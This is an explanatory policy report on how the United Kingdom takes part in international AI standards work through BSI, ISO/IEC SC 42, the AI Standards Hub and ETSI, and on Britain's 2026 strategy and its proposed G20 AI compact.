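# The United Kingdom and international AI standards: the AI Standards Hub, ISO/IEC and the EU AI Act

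## How AI standards are made and who speaks for the UK

A technical standard is a document in which experts have agreed how people should make, manage, measure or test something. Following it is normally voluntary. Committees of engineers, lawyers, academics and company representatives now write standards for artificial intelligence, on subjects including vocabulary, data quality, risk management and testing for bias. Since 2021 British governments have treated this work as a way to shape AI rules beyond the UK's borders. The UK takes part through its national standards body, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which represents the country in international standards work and votes on its behalf. Since 2022 the government has also backed the AI Standards Hub, a partnership that tracks AI standards and trains people to use and write them, but has no vote.

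The main international forum for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are federations of national bodies. They run a joint technical committee on information technology, called JTC 1. SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

ISO standards are voluntary. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's strategy for digital standards, counts this as an advantage over regulation because voluntary standards can adapt more easily as technology changes. A supplier must still comply or lose the business if a buyer writes a standard into a contract or a public authority makes it a condition of a tender. A law can also treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a firm has met its legal requirements, as the EU AI Act does.

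Certification is another route, and the best AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work rather than how accurate or safe any one model is. *Formal AI Standardization*, by two BSI managers (Jones and Tan, 2023), lists its requirements: an AI policy, planning, risk assessment, competent staff and a programme of internal audits. A company could meet all of these and still release a poor model, but it would have a documented process for detecting the problem.

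Because these are requirements on an organisation, an outside auditor can check them and issue a certificate. This is a form of conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, assesses the certification bodies that do this work against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. UKAS presents this standard as the assurance that they work to international norms.

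BSI also sells certification, and it was the first body that UKAS accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. When it announced this in November 2025, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors and reported that 26% of business leaders in its global survey said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. BSI has a commercial interest in both the warning and the number. Still, once enough customers ask for the certificate, companies need to follow the standard to win their business, even though it is voluntary.

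### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years to write. According to meeting notes published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI in Tokyo in October 2019. The committee approved a study justifying the project in April 2020. That October, it approved the project plan and gave the work to its first working group, which handles foundational standards.

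A project of this kind normally begins with a ballot on a new work item, in which national bodies decide whether they want the standard and whether they will supply people to write it. Experts in a working group then write drafts. A project editor keeps the text and records the group's decision on each comment. The text goes to the committee's national members as a committee draft when the group thinks it is ready. They send back comments, often hundreds, and there may be more than one round.

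The next version, the Draft International Standard, goes to a wider vote, with one vote per country. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rules, the draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final draft goes to one more vote before publication.

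OpenAI released ChatGPT about three years into the work on ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) included amendments for generative AI among the extensions of earlier work. The delay results from drafting standards through rounds of comments, since each round gives more countries a chance to object and leaves the editors with more to reconcile.

Between the ballots, the committee works by consensus. Jones and Tan reproduce the ISO and IEC definition, which is general agreement marked by the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take all views into account. A note adds that "consensus need not imply unanimity". The committee can therefore overrule a lone objector, but a group that matters to the market and keeps objecting is much harder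 to override. In practice, it is largely the people running the meeting who judge which objections are substantial and which interests are important. Much of the bargaining is therefore over before the final vote, and a country that turns up only to vote has missed most of its chances to change the text.

### Who runs SC 42

JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO. Wael William Diab, also an American, has chaired the committee since the start, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. Neither post gives the United States an extra vote, but the secretariat handles the ballots and documents, and the chair steers the meetings in which members seek consensus.

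Five working groups do most of the writing. They cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational methods. In November 2024 their leaders, called convenors, came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. SC 42 also runs joint working groups with other committees. Two British experts, Adam Leon Smith for SC 42 and Stuart Reid for the software engineering committee, SC 7, convened the joint group on testing AI systems.

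Countries join SC 42 either as participating members, which have a duty to vote and contribute, or as observing members, which follow the work and may comment. The UK is a participating member. In 2023 Jones and Tan counted 37 participating and 22 observing countries. A year later ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported a total of 65 members, with 40 participating and 25 observing, although the same document elsewhere gives the number of participating members as 45. More than 800 experts were then taking part, and organisations such as the OECD, Consumers International and the European Commission had liaison status, which gives them access to documents but no vote.

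SC 42's output has grown quickly, from 20 published projects in 2023 to 32 by September 2024, with another 44 under way. ISO now lists 58 standards from the committee that contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This gives a rough idea of the committee's output but may not equal the total number published.

### ART/1 and the British vote

BSI settles the British position in a mirror committee called ART/1, which follows the international committee's drafts and decides what the UK should say about them. BSI's *ART/1* describes the committee's remit as mirroring both SC 42, the international committee, and JTC 21, the European committee writing the standards that support the EU AI Act, as well as producing some purely British standards. In mid-2026 ART/1 had 110 items in progress and 45 published.

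The committee had 118 experts in 2023. According to Jones and Tan, 24% came from universities and research institutions, 18% from large companies, 14% from small and medium-sized firms, 6% from government and 4% from non-profit organisations. A further 16% were classed as individual experts.

When a draft arrives from SC 42, members of ART/1 read it and comment clause by clause, usually proposing replacement wording. BSI's process also includes a public comment stage, when people outside the committee can respond. To reach a single UK position, members then remove duplicates, argue over contradictory comments, and agree which ones to submit. They also agree whether to vote to approve the draft, reject it with technical reasons, or abstain. These decisions require consensus too, so if a software company and a consumer group want opposite things from a clause, they have to find wording both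 can accept, or the UK may submit no comment on it. Civil servants can argue their case in the committee, but BSI submits the comments and casts the vote.

British experts can also join SC 42's working groups. Under the ISO/IEC Directives they do so in a personal capacity, and need not repeat the national position. Some become project editors. In October 2020, SC 42 reappointed the editors of eleven projects, four of which had British editors. Smith edited two of those four, on bias and on a quality model for AI systems, and by 2026 was also deputy chair of ART/1, so the British presence depends partly on a few very active people.

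Official descriptions can overstate the UK's role in this work. The AI Standards Hub's *The UK's National AI Strategy*, which sets out the government's position, lists concepts and terminology among the subjects on which the UK was leading at ISO/IEC. But the editor SC 42 reappointed for the main terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, was from Germany. A country can lead in other ways, such as proposing a project, so a claim of leadership does not necessarily mean that the country edited the standard.

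BSI usually adopts an international standard as a British Standard after it is published. It issued ISO/IEC 42001 as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and withdrew that edition in March 2026, probably just to relabel it. BSI's plans had long listed the document as a future European standard as well, and a European edition would replace the British one but leave the international standard in place.

### The AI Standards Hub

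The system's obvious weakness is that it depends on volunteers who know it exists and have the time to take part. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 proposed help for them, which led to the Hub. On 12 January 2022 the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* announced a pilot to increase the British contribution to global AI standards, led by the Alan Turing Institute with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The full launch followed on 12 October 2022, backed by the culture and digital department and the government's Office for AI, according to AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022).

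Each founding partner brought something different. The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, had researchers and a network of universities. BSI had the formal seat in ISO and IEC and knew the procedures. It also had a standard to promote, ISO/IEC 42001. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* reports that Scott Steedman, BSI's director-general of standards, said at the launch that BSI would champion the standard in the UK. NPL, which maintains the country's primary measurement standards, brought expertise in measurement. That expertise matters because a requirement that an AI system be "robust" means little until somebody can measure robustness.

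The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four pillars:

- an observatory, built around a searchable database of published and draft standards
- community and collaboration, through workshops, events and online forums
- knowledge and training, for people who want to apply standards or help write them
- research and analysis, such as surveys of the field and studies of gaps in it

None of this involves writing standards, and the Hub has no seat or vote in SC 42. It can interest a small company or a charity in standards and teach its staff how a committee draft works, but to affect the text, they still have to join ART/1 or comment through BSI. The Hub's influence on standards is therefore indirect, and hard to separate from what its partners would have done anyway. *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) assessed the pilot, and the Department for Science,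 Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has since commissioned another independent evaluation.

UKAS was not a partner at the launch, but it joined the original three as a partner at the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026), held in Glasgow that March. Its addition fits the field's move from writing standards to auditing against them.

DSIT, which took over digital policy in 2023, is now the government department that backs the Hub, and the trade association techUK describes the Hub as government-funded. It is less clear than in 2022 who leads it. The AI Standards Hub describes itself as a partnership and names no lead organisation. The Turing is still involved. Its staff helped to open and close the Glasgow summit, and one of its research managers was supporting the Hub's development. But Florian Ostmann, who had led the Hub's work at the Turing, had by then moved to the London School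 of Economics.

The institute has also been changing course. Computer Weekly reported that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. In 2026 a review by its public funder, UKRI, found its value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By 30 November an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Even so, a civilian service for people who want to join standards committees is not an obvious fit for a defence-centred institute. NPL looks more settled in the role. It calls itself a founding partner of the Hub and is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement to support AI testing and assurance.

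### Which department does what

Responsibility for standards is split between three government departments. As of June 2026, DSIT leads on digital technologies, including their standards, and sponsors NPL. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) leads on relations with BSI, which casts the UK's vote on AI standards. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) supports technology diplomacy, which includes making the British case on standards to other governments. Because DSIT is responsible for AI policy but DBT manages the relationship with BSI, officials have to coordinate before they can put a common view to ART/1.

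The centre of government may also be taking on some of this work. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office published the renewed AI security partnership with Canada, which includes collaboration on technical standards.

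## Whether standards work gives the UK influence abroad

### The government's case

The UK government's case for standards work has changed little in five years. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 presented standards as a way to ease trade, open markets to British firms and build safety into AI products. *Shaping Tomorrow*, the digital standards strategy published on 17 June 2026, extended the argument to other technologies, including quantum computing and semiconductors.

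The trade case for standards work starts from the barriers that remain when tariffs are low. The UK government cites a 2025 World Bank report which found that non-tariff measures, most of them linked to standards, affect nearly 90% of world trade, up from 15% in the 1990s. If foreign buyers demand compliance with a standard that already matches British practice, British exporters have less to change. Firms that helped write the standard also know its requirements early.

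The government also cites an estimate that standards account for about 23% of UK GDP growth since 2000. DSIT took this from a 2022 study by the economics consultancy Cebr, and BSI hosts the study on its website. The estimate is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because it covers standards of every kind, and the gains behind it, such as lower production costs, come from using a standard, regardless of who wrote it.

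The argument about security and values depends on who writes the standards. Officials warn that some governments use digital standards to extend their control over new technologies, and that a badly drafted standard could permit intrusive uses. For example, a surveillance camera standard with a data field for ethnicity would make it easier for every buyer to collect that information. Ministers also want standards to perform some of the functions of regulation.

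The 2026 strategy has four objectives. The government wants standards to bring economic value to the UK and to reflect British values and security needs. It wants the system that produces them to stay open and led by experts. It also wants to lead alongside like-minded partners, its term for states that share its aims.

Officials plan to place British experts in leadership posts over the long term, such as seats on the governing bodies of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They intend to supply these experts through grants, secondments and mentoring. The plan is sensible if much of the bargaining happens before the vote, as it does in SC 42. But the action plan contains no target number of posts, no budget and no deadlines. The government promised to report publicly on its progress every year, and without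 targets it will be hard to tell from those reports whether the plan is working.

### What became of the strategy

Keir Starmer announced his resignation as prime minister five days after the strategy came out. The next day, in a review for techUK titled *The Industrial Strategy*, McGee (2026) called for policy stability. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had written the strategy and funded the Hub.

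The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet gives AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and telecoms to the culture department. The business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, takes on new and emerging sectors. It presumably also keeps the relationship with BSI. The fact sheet does not mention digital standards, which overlap with all three portfolios.

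No minister appears to have said publicly whether the strategy still stands. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan's update to Parliament on 12 October 2026, covered cyber defence, the testing of advanced models and the response to incidents involving AI agents, but not standards or the strategy. The first annual report would be due around June 2027, and its publication would be better evidence of continuity than anything so far.

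The new government is still interested in standards. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) cites Burnham's statement to the UN in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute plans to work with AI companies on best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", but says it does not want to impose requirements.

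This route differs from the one in the June strategy. A government laboratory with access to unreleased models would first work out good practice with the developers, and BSI and the international committees would come in later, if at all. This may well be faster. It also gives a smaller role to the Hub, whose purpose is to bring outsiders into formal committees.

### The case against

Market size is one reason to doubt British influence. Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest internal markets decide which international rules take hold, because exporters need to keep access to those markets. Since leaving the EU, Britain has had only the weight of its own market.

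Large firms can also set standards without a committee. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. No national body voted on it, so the UK's seat in SC 42 gave it no influence over the protocol. The sceptics are mostly right about technical interfaces between products, but the committees still matter for subjects such as auditing and risk management, where firms want a text that regulators and customers will recognise.

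Experts are generally not paid to sit on standards committees, so they need an employer willing to give them the time, which a large technology company can do more easily than a charity. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) reports that interviewees found the standards world "impenetrable" and "excessively political". One complained of "very boring documents" and no help for newcomers. Regulators also told the Hub's partners, in roundtables and surveys, that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough.

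The last complaint is that Britain coordinates its efforts poorly, a charge made more plausible by the break-up of DSIT. Ball (2026) warned in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham may have left no one able to grasp AI policy by spreading it across departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, expected more uncertainty and a loss of focus. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that two weeks after the announcement, a parliamentary committee was still asking where the department's civil servants would go.

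These critics were writing about technology policy in general. Standards work has some protection from the upheaval, because BSI sits outside government and its committees kept their members. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that European countries did better than the United States in ISO and IEC because each channelled its views through a single coordinated national system, while American standards bodies competed with each other. Britain has such a system in BSI, which gives some reason to think its basic structure is a good one. But it may now lack a government department that knows what it wants to tell BSI's committees.

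### What the Hub's pilot measured

Supporters of the British approach often point to the Hub. techUK judged that it puts the UK "in a strong position to convene and lead international collaboration". The best source for checking this is the evaluation of the Hub's pilot, which DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. The pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with about £1.3 million of seed funding from the department.

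The pilot did well as an information service. By the end, its database held 346 standards, and users had run more than 6,000 searches. The Hub had 869 user accounts, and 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies had joined its forum for regulators. Interviewees from local government, industry, universities and civil society said the Hub had exceeded their expectations.

The evidence on international influence is much weaker. DSIT, which paid for the Hub, also collected much of the evidence on whether it was working. Its survey drew 29 replies, equal to 3.3% of account holders, and it carried out 16 interviews. One statement in the survey was that the Hub was helping the UK AI community to have "an internationally recognised voice" in the development of AI standards. Taylor and colleagues report that just under 67% of the 24 people who responded to it were "promoters", a label they used for any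 positive score, from 6 to 10 out of 10. Market researchers usually keep the label for scores of 9 or 10.

The evaluation then prints the same statement again with a different result, 56% of 25 respondents. One of the two results probably belongs to another question. The executive summary uses the higher figure. The two percentages represent only 16 and 14 people, so neither is strong evidence. Even if the 24 respondents behind the higher figure had been a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 47% to 82%. They were not a random sample, and the evaluators warn that disengaged users were less likely to reply.

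The main problem is that the question measures what users believed, which a bigger survey would not have solved. Most respondents said they had only a limited or partial understanding of technical standards before they came across the Hub. They could judge whether it had taught them something, but they were badly placed to judge how delegates from Germany or Japan regarded the UK, let alone whether a British comment had changed a clause in a draft. The interviews also suggest this, since the Hub's partners agreed that it had international influence, while its users were less sure what it had done abroad.

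To measure influence on the text, an evaluator would have to follow comments from the Hub's users through BSI and into a draft. During the pilot, the Hub recommended that users comment on four standards open for consultation, and it counted 793 clicks through to the drafts on BSI's website. The useful number would be how many of those clicks led to comments that the committee accepted, which an evaluator could work out because project editors record a decision on each comment.

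Six months was far too short a time to judge the Hub's influence. Standards take years to write, so a new body could hardly have influenced one published by March 2023. Taylor and colleagues did not expect the Hub to have met its long-term goals, and the partners complained that uncertain funding had kept them from planning further ahead. DSIT's later evaluation will be much more useful than the first if it counts accepted comments and new committee members as well as satisfied users.

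Public funding for measurement may give the UK influence more directly. NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement is a £10.5 million project, about eight times the seed funding for the Hub's pilot. If a laboratory brings a working test method to a committee, other countries may adopt it simply because nobody else has one ready. The centre still has to produce such methods, and British experts then have to get them into draft standards.

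### British posts and British texts in SC 42

The UK's record in SC 42 is better evidence than the survey, because it concerns the people who handle the drafts. More than a third of the projects whose editors SC 42 reappointed in 2020 had British editors, a large share for one country among dozens. But half of that share depended on one person, Adam Leon Smith, and would have been lost if he had changed jobs. British experts also convened one joint group, but in 2024 they convened none of the five main working groups.

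Editors have real power over wording, because when comments conflict they often draft the compromise that everyone else reacts to. But they have to carry out what the group decides, and a British editor who faithfully writes down a Japanese proposal has done the job well without adding to British influence. The number of posts the UK holds is therefore a measure of its access, but only a rough guide to what it gained from that access.

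International standards that began as British ones are stronger evidence of influence, and well-known examples exist outside AI. ISO based its quality management standard, ISO 9001, on the British standard BS 5750. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, grew out of another, BS 7799. Both became the basis of large certification industries. ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the same family of management system standards, so it partly derives from British practice, whoever proposed it. But that influence dates from the 1970s and 1990s, so it cannot be a result of the policy that began in 2021.

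SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 to set requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells a British edition and is itself one of those certification bodies, so the standard matters a great deal to it commercially, but this does not show that the UK shaped the text. Showing that would require the original project proposal, the names of the editors, and a comparison between what ART/1 asked for and what SC 42 published.

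### From a British code to a European standard

That kind of comparison is possible for ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. It is the government's best example, and its history is fairly easy to follow.

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart published guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In May 2024 DSIT consulted on a draft code of practice that drew on the guidelines, and said it hoped to turn the code into a global standard. The final version, published in January 2025, was voluntary and had 13 principles. They run from designing a system with security in mind to disposing properly of its data and models at the end of its life, and they cover threats particular to AI, such as an attacker tampering with training data.

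DSIT then took the code to ETSI, whose committee on securing AI published a technical specification in April 2025 built around the same 13 principles. A specification needs approval only from ETSI's own members, but a full European standard must also pass a vote of national standards bodies, which the text did by the end of 2025. National bodies have to adopt a European standard as their own and withdraw any that conflict with it, so a British code became a national standard across much of Europe in about a year. The UK government credits "significant UK government input" from DSIT and the NCSC, and the match between the code and the standard supports this claim.

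The choice of ETSI, which has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, helped because companies and government bodies can join it directly. British officials could therefore submit their own text and work on it throughout the drafting. In SC 42, they would first have had to persuade ART/1 and then wait for a ballot on whether to start the project. Salaried civil servants also did much of the early writing, so the shortage of volunteers mattered less.

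Britain had used this route before, for the security of internet-connected consumer products. The government published a code of practice in 2018, which ETSI turned into a specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Two successes by the same method are unlikely to be luck, and they are good evidence against the view that only large markets can shape standards.

They do not refute it, though. Most governments and companies want roughly the same thing from basic cyber security, and the British had American support before they wrote the AI code. No large firm or bloc stood to lose much. A dispute over how to measure bias, or how much a developer must disclose, would be a harder test of British influence.

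EN 304 223 is voluntary, so it will change what companies do only if customers ask for it or regulators rely on it. In Europe the biggest source of demand will probably be the EU AI Act, and the job of writing the Act's main standards went to JTC 21.

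## Working with allies and with everyone else

The allied agencies behind the early guidelines and ETSI's open membership both helped turn the British code on AI cyber security into a European standard. Most advice about whom the UK should work with leans towards either allies or open committees.

### A coalition or an open table

Supporters of a coalition fear that some states use standards to extend their control over technology. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Many developing countries turn ITU standards into national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Britain cannot watch every proposal alone, but like-minded partners can divide up the drafts, warn each other about bad clauses and vote together.

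Think tanks now tend to make this case in terms of "middle powers". Maddox et al. (2026), in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, define these as internationally influential countries other than the US and China, and want "coalitions of the willing" to be an overarching goal of British foreign policy. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada are each too small to get far alone, so middle powers should combine their expertise, resources and standards. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges the UK to help them do so.

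The argument for openness is that an international standard is useful only if people adopt it widely. A British exporter gains little from a standard that buyers in India or China ignore. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, members are to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and under WTO guidance from 2000, the bodies writing those standards should be open to all members. A standard written only by allies has a weaker claim to be international, and the countries left out have good reason to write a rival. The British International Studies Association's *AI Policy Lab Executive Summary* (2026) also warns of the risks of being a regulatory outlier, which could apply to a coalition as well as to a single country.

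If 40 participating members of SC 42 vote and none abstains, a draft needs 27 votes in favour to pass, and 11 votes against will block it. The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, including the US, Japan, Germany and the UK, are a fair stand-in for Britain and its usual allies. Voting together, they would be one vote short of blocking a draft and 17 short of passing one. Even this assumes that BSI and the other national standards bodies would vote as their governments wished.

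This may be why the UK government, in its 2026 strategy, wants partners "beyond traditional allies to include more middle ground and developing countries". The strategy contains both views of cooperation. The government tells officials to "push back collectively against common challenges", and it also wants participation in standards bodies to stay open, merit-based and led by experts. It accepts that partners with whom the UK disagrees bring useful expertise, and asks officials to encourage them to take part while protecting British interests. The strategy does not name China or any country with which the UK plans joint projects.

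The two aims are compatible if the allies act as a caucus inside an open committee, agreeing their comments beforehand and then arguing for them in front of everyone. They conflict if the allies write the standard elsewhere and present it to other countries as finished. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that government AI institutes choose among three models of cooperation according to the subject of the standard: the Seoul Declaration signatories alone, the signatories with China, or a group open to all countries. That approach seems right. Allied agencies may share sensitive methods for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and they would be foolish to circulate them to 40 countries. A standard for vocabulary or auditing, however, becomes more useful as more countries adopt it.

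### What coordination has produced

The Hub looked for foreign partners early. Its first contacts included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Standards Council of Canada, the German electrotechnical association VDE and the OECD. For the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2023, it proposed a workshop with panellists from Canada and Australia and was approaching others from Japan and Singapore, according to the IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*.

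These contacts have mostly led to more meetings. The OECD helped organise both of the Hub's later summits, and NIST and the Canadian council sent speakers to each. The link with VDE is harder to see. Sebastian Hallensleben, who used to run its AI work, spoke at the second summit, but he came as chair of JTC 21, the European committee.

A more ambitious idea was an international network of similar bodies, with the Hub as its secretariat. That could have given the UK some of the quiet influence that ANSI has in SC 42. The network does not seem to have been set up. Neither summit programme mentions it, and the partnership that now runs the Hub is entirely British.

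The G7 has worked on standards at a higher political level. Under the British presidency in 2021, its digital ministers agreed a framework for collaboration on digital technical standards. In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asked companies developing advanced AI to support international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate. The main practical result is a reporting scheme run by the OECD, in which companies publish answers to questions about how they manage risk. The answers are useful for comparing companies, but an auditor could not certify a company against the questionnaire.

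Britain's bilateral agreements have a similar record, and it is hard to identify a clause in a published AI standard that any of them changed. The 2022 digital partnership with Japan covers digital standards. The September 2025 technology deal with the United States promised that the two governments' AI institutes would work towards best practice in measurement and standards for AI models. By July 2026 that deal was reportedly "on ice", according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The partnership with Canada was renewed only in October 2026, too recently to have produced anything.

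The trouble with the American deal also raises the question of who counts as like-minded. Chatham House describes the UK and the US as "commercially entwined but normatively estranged", citing disputes over online safety and digital taxes, and notes that Washington temporarily limited access to the latest American AI models. Chatham House still recommends setting standards within existing alliances, and gives the example of common rules for cloud computing in NATO, which would let allies buy together and avoid dependence on one supplier. The example is a good one because the allies are the customers, so they can write a standard into their own contracts without persuading China or anyone else to adopt it.

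Ministers had already begun to seek partners other than the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said other countries had shown interest in the AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that could exploit security weaknesses. She also promised that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models at a July meeting of the institutes. Other countries wanted something practical from the UK, which gives it more to bargain with than a general promise to cooperate.

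### Two summits and a statement

The Hub's own summits were closer to the open model. The Hub held the first in London on 17 and 18 March 2025 with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The programme of the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* lists speakers including senior officials from ISO, IEC, the ITU, ETSI and the European Commission. Others came from NIST, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, the Brazilian software association and the AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea.

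Naying Hu, from a research academy under China's industry ministry, also spoke, on a panel with Kit Kitamura of the Japanese institute and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Few other British events on AI policy brought all of those people together.

The second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, dealt more with testing and auditing. The AI Standards Hub invited people to attend in person and streamed the sessions to everyone else. Officials and scientists from the UK, Canada, Singapore and the US each had five minutes to explain how their country tests AI systems. The African Union's development agency and Google DeepMind also sent speakers. No Chinese organisation appears among the speakers, but one line-up is weak evidence of a change in policy, since an invitation may have gone unanswered.

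Neither programme records a joint declaration or any commitment by attendees. Some sessions had a practical purpose. At Glasgow, security researchers and a DSIT official examined what might stop operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure from applying the new ETSI standard on AI security. Such discussions can improve a standard's next edition, but the Hub has published nothing that would let an outsider trace a change in a draft to either summit.

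In December 2025 South Korea hosted a similar event in Seoul, the International AI Standards Summit of ISO, IEC and the ITU, which adopted the Seoul Statement. According to the AI Standards Hub, the statement reaffirmed a shared commitment to international AI standards that are "human‑centred, safe, inclusive, and effective". Leaders of the same three organisations had spoken at the London summit nine months earlier, but it ended without a joint text.

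The statement contains no technical requirements and binds no company. Its main value is that it came from the organisations that write the standards, so critics can cite it against them, such as when a committee drafting rules on bias includes nobody from the groups the bias affects. BSI's digital director, David Cuckow, joined a Glasgow panel on putting it into practice. It is unclear whether the UK contributed to the wording.

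The Seoul Statement is easily confused with the Seoul Declaration, which came out of the governments' summit in May 2024. One session description in the Hub's programme wrongly dated the "Seoul statement" to that summit. The difference matters for the choice of partners, because the declaration was an agreement among friendly governments and China did not sign it. The statement came from ISO, IEC and the ITU, which are open bodies with China as a member.

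### The Manchester Compact

Prime minister Andy Burnham is now trying a political route. In September 2026 he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the US and China, in 2027. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

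On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons select committees, what the agreement should cover. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names it the Manchester Compact and lists four guardrails:

- control, meaning that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- transparency, so that developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
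- independent verification, with outside experts checking how developers manage those risks
- AI for good, which means building it for purposes such as science and medicine and keeping it away from people who would misuse it

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested that independent experts could work inside the AI laboratories, according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham explained the urgency by quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and was moving into a "convening role".

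In a compact of this kind, governments could promise to make incident reporting compulsory or to give inspectors a right of entry, whereas a standards committee can only describe good practice and cannot require anyone to follow it. But a compact would probably be short and general. For the guardrail on control, a standard would have to specify what counts as going wrong, how quickly an operator must be able to stop the system, and which test proves it. Without those details, two governments could agree to the same wording and enforce quite different things.

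The rules for reaching agreement differ as well. SC 42 can publish a standard over the objections of the United States or China. G20 declarations normally need the support of every member, although South Africa got one adopted in Johannesburg in 2025 while the US stayed away. Standards also have an established process for revision when the technology changes, whereas leaders would have to reopen a compact, and by then several may have left office.

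Burnham's plan also gives companies a smaller role than the standards strategy does. In June, the UK government promised to champion an "industry-led approach". Three months later, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, Burnham said governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions on AI. These positions can be compatible if ministers decide how much risk is acceptable and engineers decide how to measure it. The AI Security Institute is supposed to connect these two kinds of decision. It has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where the US hands over the presidency.

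A full agreement looks unlikely. *Breaking the deadlock* (Wilkinson et al., 2026) judges global coordination on AI "close to impossible" at present, because the US and China put national advantage first. It advises governments to prepare for the cooperation that might follow an AI-driven crisis. Burnham's evidence to the committee suggests that pressure is growing. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

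Britain also faces difficulties at home. It is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking other countries to accept commitments that it has not yet written into law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, reports American reservations and a very tight timetable.

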